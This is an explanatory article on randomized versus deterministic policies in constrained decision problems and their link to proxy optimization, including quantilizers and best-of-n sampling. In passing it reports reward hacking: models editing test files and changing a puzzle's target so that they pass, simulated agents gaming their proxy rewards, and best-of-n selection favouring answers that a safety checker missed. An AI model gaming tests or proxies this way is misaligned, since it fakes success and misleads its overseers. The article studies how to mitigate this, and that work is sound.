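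*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two settings directly. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, and they could edit both the solution file and the test file. The proxy was passing the test, and the true goal was a correct expression for the original puzzle. One model couldn't reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

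| Model | Training | Hacking rate, greedy | Hacking rate, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | examples, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Greedy decoding did not reduce hacking in either model. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the larger model's training had concentrated its probability on one standard hack, which greedy decoding selects almost every time. The lower hacking rate at temperature 1 doesn't necessarily mean the model solved more puzzles, since a sampled answer can also fail the test. The smaller model is closer to the weekly rule, because it still hacked about three fifths of the time without sampling, and whether it hacked depended mostly on the puzzle.

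Setting the temperature to 0 may not make a model fully deterministic. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests how well models write programs that build 3D objects, ran Gemini 3 models repeatedly at temperature 0. The models' reasoning varied from run to run, though their final outputs were nearly identical.

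## What does an agent lose when it may not randomize?

If an agent has one objective and can see the full state, forbidding it to randomize doesn't lower the best performance it can achieve, because some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. Shakerinava and colleagues add that one such policy is best from every starting state, so designers don't need to know where the agent will start. With a limit on average cost, there may be no optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and the best policy may depend on the starting state.

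### Limits on average cost

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 and costs 4 in tolls, or a slow route, which earns 2 and costs nothing. Its average cost may not exceed a budget of 1. A deterministic robot has to take the slow route and earns 2. A robot that takes the fast route a quarter of the time pays 1 on average and earns ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4. Until the budget reaches 4, each extra unit raises the randomizing robot's average earnings by 2 and doesn't change the deterministic robot's. With a budget of 3.9, the randomizing robot earns 9.8 on average, while the deterministic robot still earns 2.

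This is a small constrained Markov decision process, which has states, actions and transitions like an ordinary decision process, but several reward functions. The agent maximizes its value under one of them and must keep its value under each of the others within a set limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

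When an agent must stay within a cost limit, its best policy may have to be randomized. The visit counts of all policies form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The cost limit cuts off part of this polytope and creates new corners where the cut crosses edges between old ones. If the best remaining point is a new corner, only a randomized policy can achieve it.

Szepesvári uses an example with two states, left and right, to show how large the loss can be. In the left state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main objective and −1 on a second one. In the right state, it can only stay, earning 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second objective must average at least 0. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.51 and on the right with probability 0.49. Always moving right gives the second objective an average of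 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, which breaks the limit. A deterministic agent must therefore stay on the left, and it earns 0.49, the least any policy can earn. An agent that moves right about 96% of the time earns 0.98, close to the 1 it could earn without the limit.

The best probability of moving right depends on where the agent starts. If it starts on the left with probability 0.75, it may move right only a third of the time. So no single memoryless policy is best for every starting distribution.

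The best policies need little randomness, however. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. With one limit, the agent needs to randomize between two actions in only one state. If the objectives discount the future at different rates, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that the agent can stop randomizing after some step. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies constrained goals that involve returning to certain states repeatedly. For these goals, a mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal if the agent also has one bit of memory.

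### Penalties and budgets for every run

Designers might try to avoid the problem by replacing the limit with a penalty. If the robot loses 2 for each unit of cost, the fast route is worth 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, the same as the slow one. With a smaller penalty it always takes the fast route, and with a larger one it always takes the slow route. At exactly 2, it is indifferent between all mixtures of the two, so it has no reason to choose the one that uses the fast route a quarter of the time.

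*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. The paper solves this by making the penalty rate part of the state and letting it change over time. To apply this to the robot, suppose the rate starts at 1.95 and each trip changes it by a tenth of the difference between the trip's cost and the budget. The robot takes the fast route whenever the rate is below 2. The first trip costs 4, so the rate rises by 0.3 to 2.25. Three slow trips then lower it to 2.15, 2.05 and 1.95, and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the fast route on every fourth trip and earns 4 on average without randomizing. A deterministic agent can therefore recover the loss if it can remember the current rate and the limit applies to the average cost over many trips.

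Some limits must hold on every run. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a car, which needs enough fuel on each trip, not just on average. The paper proves that if an agent must stay within budget at all times, any randomized policy can be replaced by a deterministic one that is at least as good. At each decision, the deterministic policy takes the highest-value action that the randomized policy might have taken. Those actions were all safe already, so the replacement also stays within budget. If the delivery robot has a limit of 1 on every trip, it may never take the fast route, and randomizing gains it nothing.

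The agent does need to remember its cost so far. Suppose the first half of a journey costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total may never exceed 1, and a shortcut on the second half costs 1 and earns 100. An agent that remembers its cost can take the shortcut whenever the first half cost 0, which earns 50 on average, while one that doesn't must never take it.

So the large losses come from limits on averages. The designers may not want the extra reward, though, because with A, B and C, being able to randomize within an average budget raised the proxy and lowered the true goal.

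### The difficulty of finding a deterministic policy

A ban on randomizing can also make the best permitted policy much harder to find. If the agent may randomize, the designer can treat the visit counts F(s,a) as unknowns and solve

maximize Σ R(s,a) F(s,a)
subject to Σ C(s,a) F(s,a) ≤ B,

where C is the cost and B the budget. The counts must also be non-negative and satisfy the arrival equations. Everything here is linear in F, so standard linear programming finds the best counts efficiently, and some memoryless policy matches them.

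A deterministic memoryless policy must also have only one action in each state with a count above zero. The average of two sets of counts that meet this condition usually doesn't meet it, so the space of permitted counts is no longer convex and linear programming doesn't apply.

Feinberg (2000) proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether some route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to its start.

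In Szepesvári's short version of the argument, each point in the network is a state, and each link out of it is an action. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point, and the discount factor γ is one half. If a deterministic agent returns to the start every m steps, its value is 1/(1 − γ^m). In a network of four points, a route through all of them is worth 16/15, a three-step loop 8/7, a two-step loop 4/3, and never returning 1. Two limits can together require the value to be exactly 16/15. A deterministic policy satisfies them only if it follows a route through all four points, so finding such a policy solves the network problem.

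A randomized agent can also achieve a value of 16/15 by following a two-step loop with probability 1/5 and otherwise a route that never returns, even if the network has no complete route. The problem is easier for this agent because it can find a solution without determining whether a complete route exists.

This advantage mostly disappears when the budget applies to every run. McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy is then NP-hard whether or not the agent may randomize, because choosing actions within a budget includes, as a special case, the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity.

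### Approximate solutions

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows how to find nearly optimal deterministic policies when the number of steps is fixed. The method reverses the problem by looking for the lowest-cost policy that achieves a given value. It adds to each state a demand, the value the agent must still earn on average from that point. When the agent acts, it divides the remaining demand among the states that might come next.

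Suppose the delivery robot starts at one of four equally likely depots, with the same two routes from each. An overall demand of 4 can become a demand of 10 at one depot and 2 at each of the others. The robot then takes the fast route only from the depot with a demand of 10, and its average cost is 1. Once demands are part of the state, minimizing the cost is an ordinary decision problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the last step.

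There may be far too many possible demands, and too many ways to divide them. The method therefore rounds demands down to a grid and allocates them to the possible next states one at a time. The resulting policy stays within budget, and its value is within a chosen margin ε of the best deterministic policy's. For H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of size at most r, the running time grows as

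H⁷ S⁵ A r³ / ε³.

Halving the margin multiplies this by 8, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128. With 10 steps, 20 states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁶. That is impractical for such a small problem, though far less than the roughly 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies that depend on the state and the time step. The formula is an upper limit, and McMahan describes a faster version. The policy is deterministic but not memoryless, because it must keep track of its current demand.

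The method allows only one limit, and it can't handle a limit on the probability of overspending. With several limits, or a limit on that probability, no efficient algorithm can find even an approximate solution that respects the limits exactly, unless P = NP. A follow-up paper, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), gives an efficient method that lets the policy exceed its limits by a small margin. It covers deterministic policies with several limits on averages, among other cases. A designer who uses it must accept slight violations or set the limits a little tighter than necessary.

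### Learning with noise and then switching it off

These methods assume that the designer can list all the states. For robots with continuous movements, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) trains a deterministic policy by adding noise either to every action or to the policy's parameters once before each run. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the reward, and it increases the penalty on any limit that the agent exceeds. The designer switches the noise off after training.

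Switching off the noise after training changes an agent's average cost. Suppose that a robot moving at speed x incurs a cost of x², its average cost may not exceed 1, and the noise in its speed has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1. During training, a robot with an intended speed of x has an average cost of x² + 0.1, so it can choose a speed of up to about 0.95. Without noise, its cost at that speed is only 0.9. If the cost curve were concave instead, removing the noise would raise the average cost, so a robot trained to the limit would exceed it.

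Montenegro and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best deterministic policy under certain assumptions, mainly that training can't stall at a policy much worse than the best. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly 16 to 64, depending on how strongly that assumption holds. For the earlier method of Rozada and colleagues, which trains without noise in the policy, the factor is about 260,000. But even the best deterministic policy can be worse than a randomized one. If the delivery robot has only two routes and no memory of earlier trips, no training method can find it a deterministic policy worth more than 2.

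### Agents that can't tell states apart

A deterministic agent can also lose when it has a single objective but can't see the full state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of two actions earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other earns −R and leaves it where it is. The rewarded action is different in each state.

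A memoryless deterministic agent always takes the same action, because it always sees the same thing. It earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that chooses each action by coin toss earns 0 on average. An agent that alternates between the actions makes at most one mistake, at the start. The table shows average values for R = 1 and γ = 0.9 when both starting states are equally likely.

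| Agent | Value |
|---|---|
| sees the state | 10 |
| alternates between the actions | 9 |
| tosses a coin at every step | 0 |
| always takes the same action | −9 |

All these gaps grow in proportion to R, so the loss from forbidding randomness has no upper limit. But flipping a coin closes only half the gap between the worst agent and the alternating one, and an agent with one bit of memory can do better without randomizing.

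A commenter on the forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* compares this problem to the absent-minded driver puzzle from decision theory. A driver comes to two identical junctions, one after the other, and can't remember at either whether they have already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who can't randomize must do the same thing at both junctions, so they get 0 if they turn and 1 if they drive on. Driving on with probability 2/3 at each junction is worth 2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + 4/9 × 1, or about 1.33. A driver who could remember passing the first junction would turn at the second and get 4.

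Memory has similar benefits in larger problems. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) trained agents on a partly observed task with a cost limit. Lengthening the agent's history from 0 to 4 raised its average reward from 1.60 to 3.33 and reduced its excess cost from 0.68 to 0.24. The best policy for an agent that saw the full state earned 4.16. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice, but finding the best one is NP-hard.

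### Opponents who can predict the agent

A deterministic agent can lose to an opponent who knows its rule, even if it has memory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. An opponent who can predict the agent's choices wins every round, however complicated the agent's sequence is. If the agent tosses a fair coin, it averages 0 whatever the opponent does. A biased coin gives only partial protection. An agent that shows heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 per round on average to an opponent who always shows tails.

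The benefit of randomizing depends on whether the opponent can adapt. Szepesvári points out that against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every strategy earns 0 on average, including always playing rock. But a player who always plays rock gives the opponent a reason to switch to paper.

The constrained problem has the same structure, with the penalty rate as the opponent. At a rate of 2, every mixture of the delivery robot's routes is equally good. The rate should rise if the robot takes the fast route more than a quarter of the time, because that exceeds the budget, and fall if the robot takes it less often. The rate should stay at 2 only if the robot takes the fast route exactly a quarter of the time.

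A deterministic agent can protect itself by basing its choices on a private signal, such as the last digit of a clock its opponent can't see. Even an opponent that knows the rule can't predict the signal. One commenter on the forum post distinguishes opponents that only observe past moves from those that can inspect the agent's algorithm. An opponent that can read both the program and its inputs can predict any deterministic agent.

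### Exploration during learning

A learning agent has to try actions whose value it doesn't yet know. Suppose the delivery robot estimates each route's value as the average of what it has earned there, starts with estimates of 0, and always takes the route with the higher estimate. If it takes the slow route first, it earns 2 and never tries the fast one.

Starting with high estimates would make the robot try both routes, but a single trial may mislead it. If the fast route earns 20 or 0 with equal probability and the first trip earns 0, the robot takes the slow route from then on. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

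The agent has to vary its actions to explore, but it doesn't have to vary them at random. If it can count trips, it could try the other route on every tenth one. Such a schedule is harder to design when there are many states, so most methods explore at random. The method of Rozada and colleagues relies instead on randomness in the environment, but Montenegro and colleagues warn that this may not expose the agent to enough different situations.

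When several states look alike to the agent, exploration also affects what it learns. Singh and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour during learning determines how often it is in each hidden state, and therefore which values Q-learning arrives at. If the agent can see the full state, a designer can let it explore and forbid randomness afterwards without changing the values it learns, but this may not hold when states are hidden.

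### The cost of a fixed menu

A designer could restrict the agent further by giving it a short menu of fixed behaviours. The loss then comes mainly from the fact that the agent can't adapt. Suppose any of n rooms may be dirty and each behaviour is a fixed list of rooms to clean. There are 2ⁿ situations, and each list is exactly right in one of them, so a menu of m lists fits at most m situations. With ten rooms and eight lists, the agent has the right list in at most 8 of 1,024 situations. Choosing from the menu at random doesn't help, because an average over the lists can't be better than the best list for the situation.

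A menu covers more situations if small mistakes are acceptable. Cleaning a clean room or leaving a dirty one counts as one mistake. With seven rooms, 16 well-chosen lists are enough to handle all 128 situations with at most one mistake. Each list is within one mistake of eight situations, and the Hamming code, a method for correcting errors in transmitted data, provides 16 lists whose groups of eight don't overlap. But the menu still has to grow quickly with the number of rooms. The same guarantee requires at least 94 lists for ten rooms and nearly 50,000 for twenty.

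One deterministic policy avoids all these mistakes by looking into each room and cleaning it if it is dirty. So a designer can ban randomness here without losing anything, but loses a lot by insisting on fixed lists. However, there are far more policies that respond to the situation than there are fixed lists. With three rooms, there are eight situations and eight possible lists for each, so there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, deterministic policies. This gives the designer many more pairs of policies to check for reversals.

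### What determinism offers in return

Predictability is the usual reason to accept these losses. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and says that deterministic policies are easier to implement and help several agents coordinate. Two robots that meet in a corridor will block each other half the time if each tosses a coin to choose a side, but never if both always keep right.

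Testing is easier too, at least when the tester can reproduce the situation exactly, because a deterministic agent that behaves well in it once will do so every time. If a randomized agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. But if a deterministic agent misbehaves on 1% of inputs, a tester who draws inputs at random needs just as many runs to have the same chance of finding one of them.

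People affected by a decision may also want a reason for it. Szepesvári observes that if a website decides at random what each customer sees, the result is harder to reproduce, explain and take responsibility for. The company can make the decision reproducible by generating the random numbers with a program and recording its settings, but this doesn't give the customer a better explanation. If a deterministic agent bases its choice on something irrelevant, such as whether it is Friday, a customer it treats worse has no better explanation than one who lost a coin toss.

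## When does randomizing protect the true goal?

A ban on randomizing would also rule out some methods that protect the true goal from a faulty proxy. Jessica Taylor proposed one of them, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), the announcement from her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes.

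A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability that the designer trusts, such as how often a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy value, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from what remains, in proportion to the base probabilities. If q is 0.1, it picks from the highest-scoring tenth of what a person might do. If q is 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that has a nonzero base probability.

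### A limit on harm

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm from action a that the proxy overlooks, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 base actions is disastrous and q is 0.1. The risk is then at most 0.001/0.1 = 1%, even if the disastrous actions have the highest proxy values, in which case a maximizer would always choose one of them.

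A smaller q raises the proxy value but weakens the limit on harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee that the true value is at least the quantilizer's proxy value minus k/q, where k is the average hidden harm of the base. Suppose the proxy values of base actions are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and one action in 1,000 causes a disaster that does 50 units of harm, so k is 0.05. The top fraction q has an average proxy value of 10 − 5q, so the true value is at least 10 − 5q − 0.05/q. This guaranteed value is 9 for q = 0.1, but only 4.95 for q = 1 or q = 0.01. At q = 1 the agent just imitates the base, which has an average proxy value of 5. At q = 0.01 the average proxy value is 9.95, but the average hidden harm could reach 5.

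Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher proxy value. To stay within the limit whichever actions are harmful, an agent can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the base does, because all the harm might lie in that action. The agent maximizes proxy value by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

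A deterministic agent can respect the limit only by choosing an action that the base already takes with probability q or more. If actions vary continuously, there may be no such action. The forum post *When to use quantilization* points out that scoring each action by a combination of its proxy value and how typical it is doesn't help, because the agent still tends to settle on one action. A deterministic agent could imitate a quantilizer by basing its choice on an irrelevant clock reading, but the limit would then apply only to harms that don't depend on the clock.

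Quantilizers also avoid a problem with agents that aim only for a good enough result. Such an agent might reach its target by building a maximizer. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as an agent that samples actions from the base distribution, and MIRI expects it to be rare if building a maximizer would be a bizarre action under that distribution.

### Where the guarantee fails

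Randomizing protects the true goal only if the base distribution is safe. If 1 in 10 base actions is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause a disaster every time. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, find the same weakness in systems that choose the highest-scoring answer from those a safety checker accepts. Staying close to the distribution of accepted answers limits how much the choice favours unsafe answers that the checker missed, but it can't remove those answers.

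Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects that the proxy misses. These effects may cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer can keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action. If the proxy can underestimate without limit but overestimate only by a fixed amount, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, only imitating has any guarantee.

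Risk also accumulates over many decisions. A 1% risk per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions, compared with about 10% for the base distribution. Harm that comes from combinations of actions can grow faster still. Suppose two drugs are dangerous only together, and doctors prescribe each to 1% of patients independently, so 1 patient in 10,000 gets both. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides on each drug separately might prescribe each to 10% of patients. Each drug would then be prescribed 10 times as often, but 1 patient in 100 would get both, which is 100 times the base rate.

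Ranking whole prescriptions instead of single drugs restores the limit of 10. For an agent that acts over time, this means quantilizing whole policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for something similar in finite decision processes, when the hidden harm is an unknown penalty in the reward function. The resulting policy can be memoryless. But because the penalties add up over time, the method covers harmful combinations of actions only if the state records the earlier actions.

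Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations as the base. In one task, a car had to climb out of a valley, and the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximizer parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In the others, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

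The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly did better than plain imitation, and only on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The learned quantilizers only approximate the ideal ones, which may partly explain these results.

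### Hedging between possible goals

Randomizing can also protect a designer who doesn't know which of several goals is the true one. Suppose there are two possible goals and two actions. The first action is worth 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second, and the second action is worth 0 under the first goal and 1 under the second. A deterministic agent has to choose one action, which may be worth 0 under the true goal. An agent that takes the first action with probability p has an expected value of p under the first goal and 1 − p under the second. Setting p to 0.5 guarantees an expected value of 0.5 whichever goal is true, while any other p gives less than 0.5 under one of the goals.

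The guarantee holds only on average, because in any single run the agent earns either 0 or 1 by the true goal. A third action worth 0.6 under both goals would have a better worst case than the mixture, without any randomness.

An agent with settled probabilities over the goals gains nothing from hedging. If it gives the first goal a probability of w, the mixture is worth

p·w + (1 − p)(1 − w).

This is linear in p, so it reaches its maximum at p = 0 or p = 1. If w is 0.7, always taking the first action is worth 0.7, and an even mixture is worth 0.5. If w is 0.5, every mixture is worth 0.5. The weighted average of two goals is itself a single goal, and for any single goal, some deterministic policy is optimal when the agent sees the full state and has no other limits.

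Hedging therefore helps only designers who want a guarantee for every possible goal without relying on probabilities. Carey justifies quantilizers in the same way, by looking for the strategy with the best worst-case result across all true goals that the demonstrations allow. An agent confident about where the hidden harm lies would instead choose the single action with the highest expected value.

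### Choosing the best of n answers

Many language-model systems use best-of-n sampling. They generate n answers to a prompt, score each with a learned reward model, and return the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model itself. The score is the proxy, and a larger n optimizes it more.

Let u be the rank by score of a single answer from the model, scaled to be uniform between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). The best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. This density is never more than n, so best-of-n sampling returns any given answer at most n times as often as a single draw would. That gives it the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but a slightly lower proxy value. For n = 10, its average rank is 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer.

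If the model may not randomize, its n answers to the same prompt are identical, so best-of-n sampling has nothing to choose from. A designer could instead have the model work through a fixed list of different answers, but if one of the first n were disastrous and scored highest, the system would choose it every time.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how the true reward changes as n grows. They define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. In one of their examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it increases with the score up to a rank of about 0.92 and then drops to zero. The averages are:

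| n | Proxy value (average rank) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Their main theorem says that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then

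0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

It rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof mistakenly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a correct version in *Whether or Where?*. As n grows, the average true reward can't switch between rising and falling more often than the true reward does when plotted against rank. The conclusion of Khalaf and colleagues therefore holds if that plot switches at most once, as in their example. Even then, the average true reward may rise throughout, so a fall is not inevitable, although they call their result the "inevitability of reward hacking". The average may also fall throughout, or fall first and then rise.

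Khalaf and colleagues also give a method, HedgeTune, for finding the hacking threshold. The designer collects a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and looks for the n at which the average true reward stops changing. Writing r(u) for the average true reward at rank u, this means solving

∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the example, the solution is n = √156, or about 12.5, and the true reward is indeed the same at n = 12 and n = 13. If the true reward changes direction more than once, a solution may be a low point instead of a peak, so the designer should also compare the average rewards. The method also needs true scores for the sample, which might come from a better but slower reward model.

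### Softer selection

A designer can also make the selection random. Soft best-of-n sampling picks each of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 all n are equally likely, which is the same as drawing a single answer. As β grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, but it hedges against errors in one proxy, not between several possible goals.

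They also propose drawing n itself at random, as one plus a number from a Poisson distribution. The resulting policy closely approximates the best policy under the usual KL penalty for moving away from the model. If the scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence from the model is at most 0.007 higher than that of the best policy with the same average score.

In their first experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model's scores served as the true reward, and the proxy matched them except that it reversed the order of the best summaries. As n grew, the true reward rose and then fell. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries, soft selection with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50.

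For the second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and used an established reward model as the true reward. As proxies, they trained much smaller reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled using the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Hacking was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training data. Where it occurred, soft selection with a well-chosen β reached the peak true reward and stayed near it as n grew. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was a single random answer. In others it fell or stayed level and then rose suddenly at large n.

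The true reward at large n depends on the proxy's errors at the highest scores. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are bell-shaped and independent of a bounded true reward, increasing n never lowers the true reward on average. If very large errors are more common than in a bell curve, but their probability still falls exponentially with their size, the true reward levels off above that of a single random answer. If the probability falls more slowly than that, the highest scores eventually carry almost no information about quality, and the true reward returns to that of a single random answer. It can fall even lower if the errors are largest for bad answers.

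Such failures were rare in their tests of 13 reward models on five tasks. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. In those six, capping n at a value chosen on separate data raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points over choosing the best of 32, and soft selection raised it by the same amount. So most of the protection in these cases came from optimizing less, which a designer could do without making the final choice random.

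*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots and found only a modest effect. With 75 candidate actions, some settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks 8 to 9 percentage points above the model's usual 43.8%. Very soft selection lost most of this gain because it discarded useful information in the scores. No single β was best for every measure and type of error.

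Another option is to correct the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model usually sees, then picks the answer with the highest corrected score. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew, but with the correction it kept improving. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure how often the chosen answer is better than a single random one. They prove that best-of-n sampling is optimal by this measure if n is well chosen, although a larger n can still lead to hacking. A variant that penalizes moving too far from the original model is also optimal, and its performance provably does not decline as n grows.

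### Why these methods don't contradict the theorem

None of these methods makes the proxy unhackable. In the table above, going from n = 12 to n = 80 raises the proxy value and lowers the true reward, which is a reversal. Capping n at 12 leaves twelve policies with no reversals, because both values rise with every increase in n up to that point. The impossibility theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates, applies when the set of policies contains an open set. Twelve policies don't contain one, and neither does a continuous range of β or q, because a single setting can't adjust the probability of each answer independently. If the agent could make even tiny independent adjustments to those probabilities, reversals would return.

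Randomness can be harmless, as with behaviours A, B and C, which have proxy values of 10, 5 and 0 and true values of 10, 6 and 0. The earlier base policy chose them with probabilities of 6%, 56% and 38%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 follows A with probability 12% and B otherwise, so it has a proxy value of 5.6 and a true value of 6.48. A deterministic agent with the same limit on harm can't take any behaviour more than twice as often as the base policy does, so it must choose B, which has a proxy value of 5 and a true value of 6. Forbidding randomness would lower the true value in this case.

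The harmful gambles between A and C are still possible mixtures, but quantilizing from this base never produces them. They move some of B's probability to C, whereas lowering q only moves probability from lower-ranked behaviours to higher-ranked ones. As with the KL penalty, lowering q can't reduce the true value if the individual behaviours have no reversals. Gui and colleagues' result implies the same for increasing n in best-of-n sampling.

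If the individual behaviours do have reversals, a quantilizer or a cap on n can only limit how far the agent follows the proxy. The designer also has to enforce the limit, because an agent that cares only about the proxy would rather use a smaller q or a larger n.
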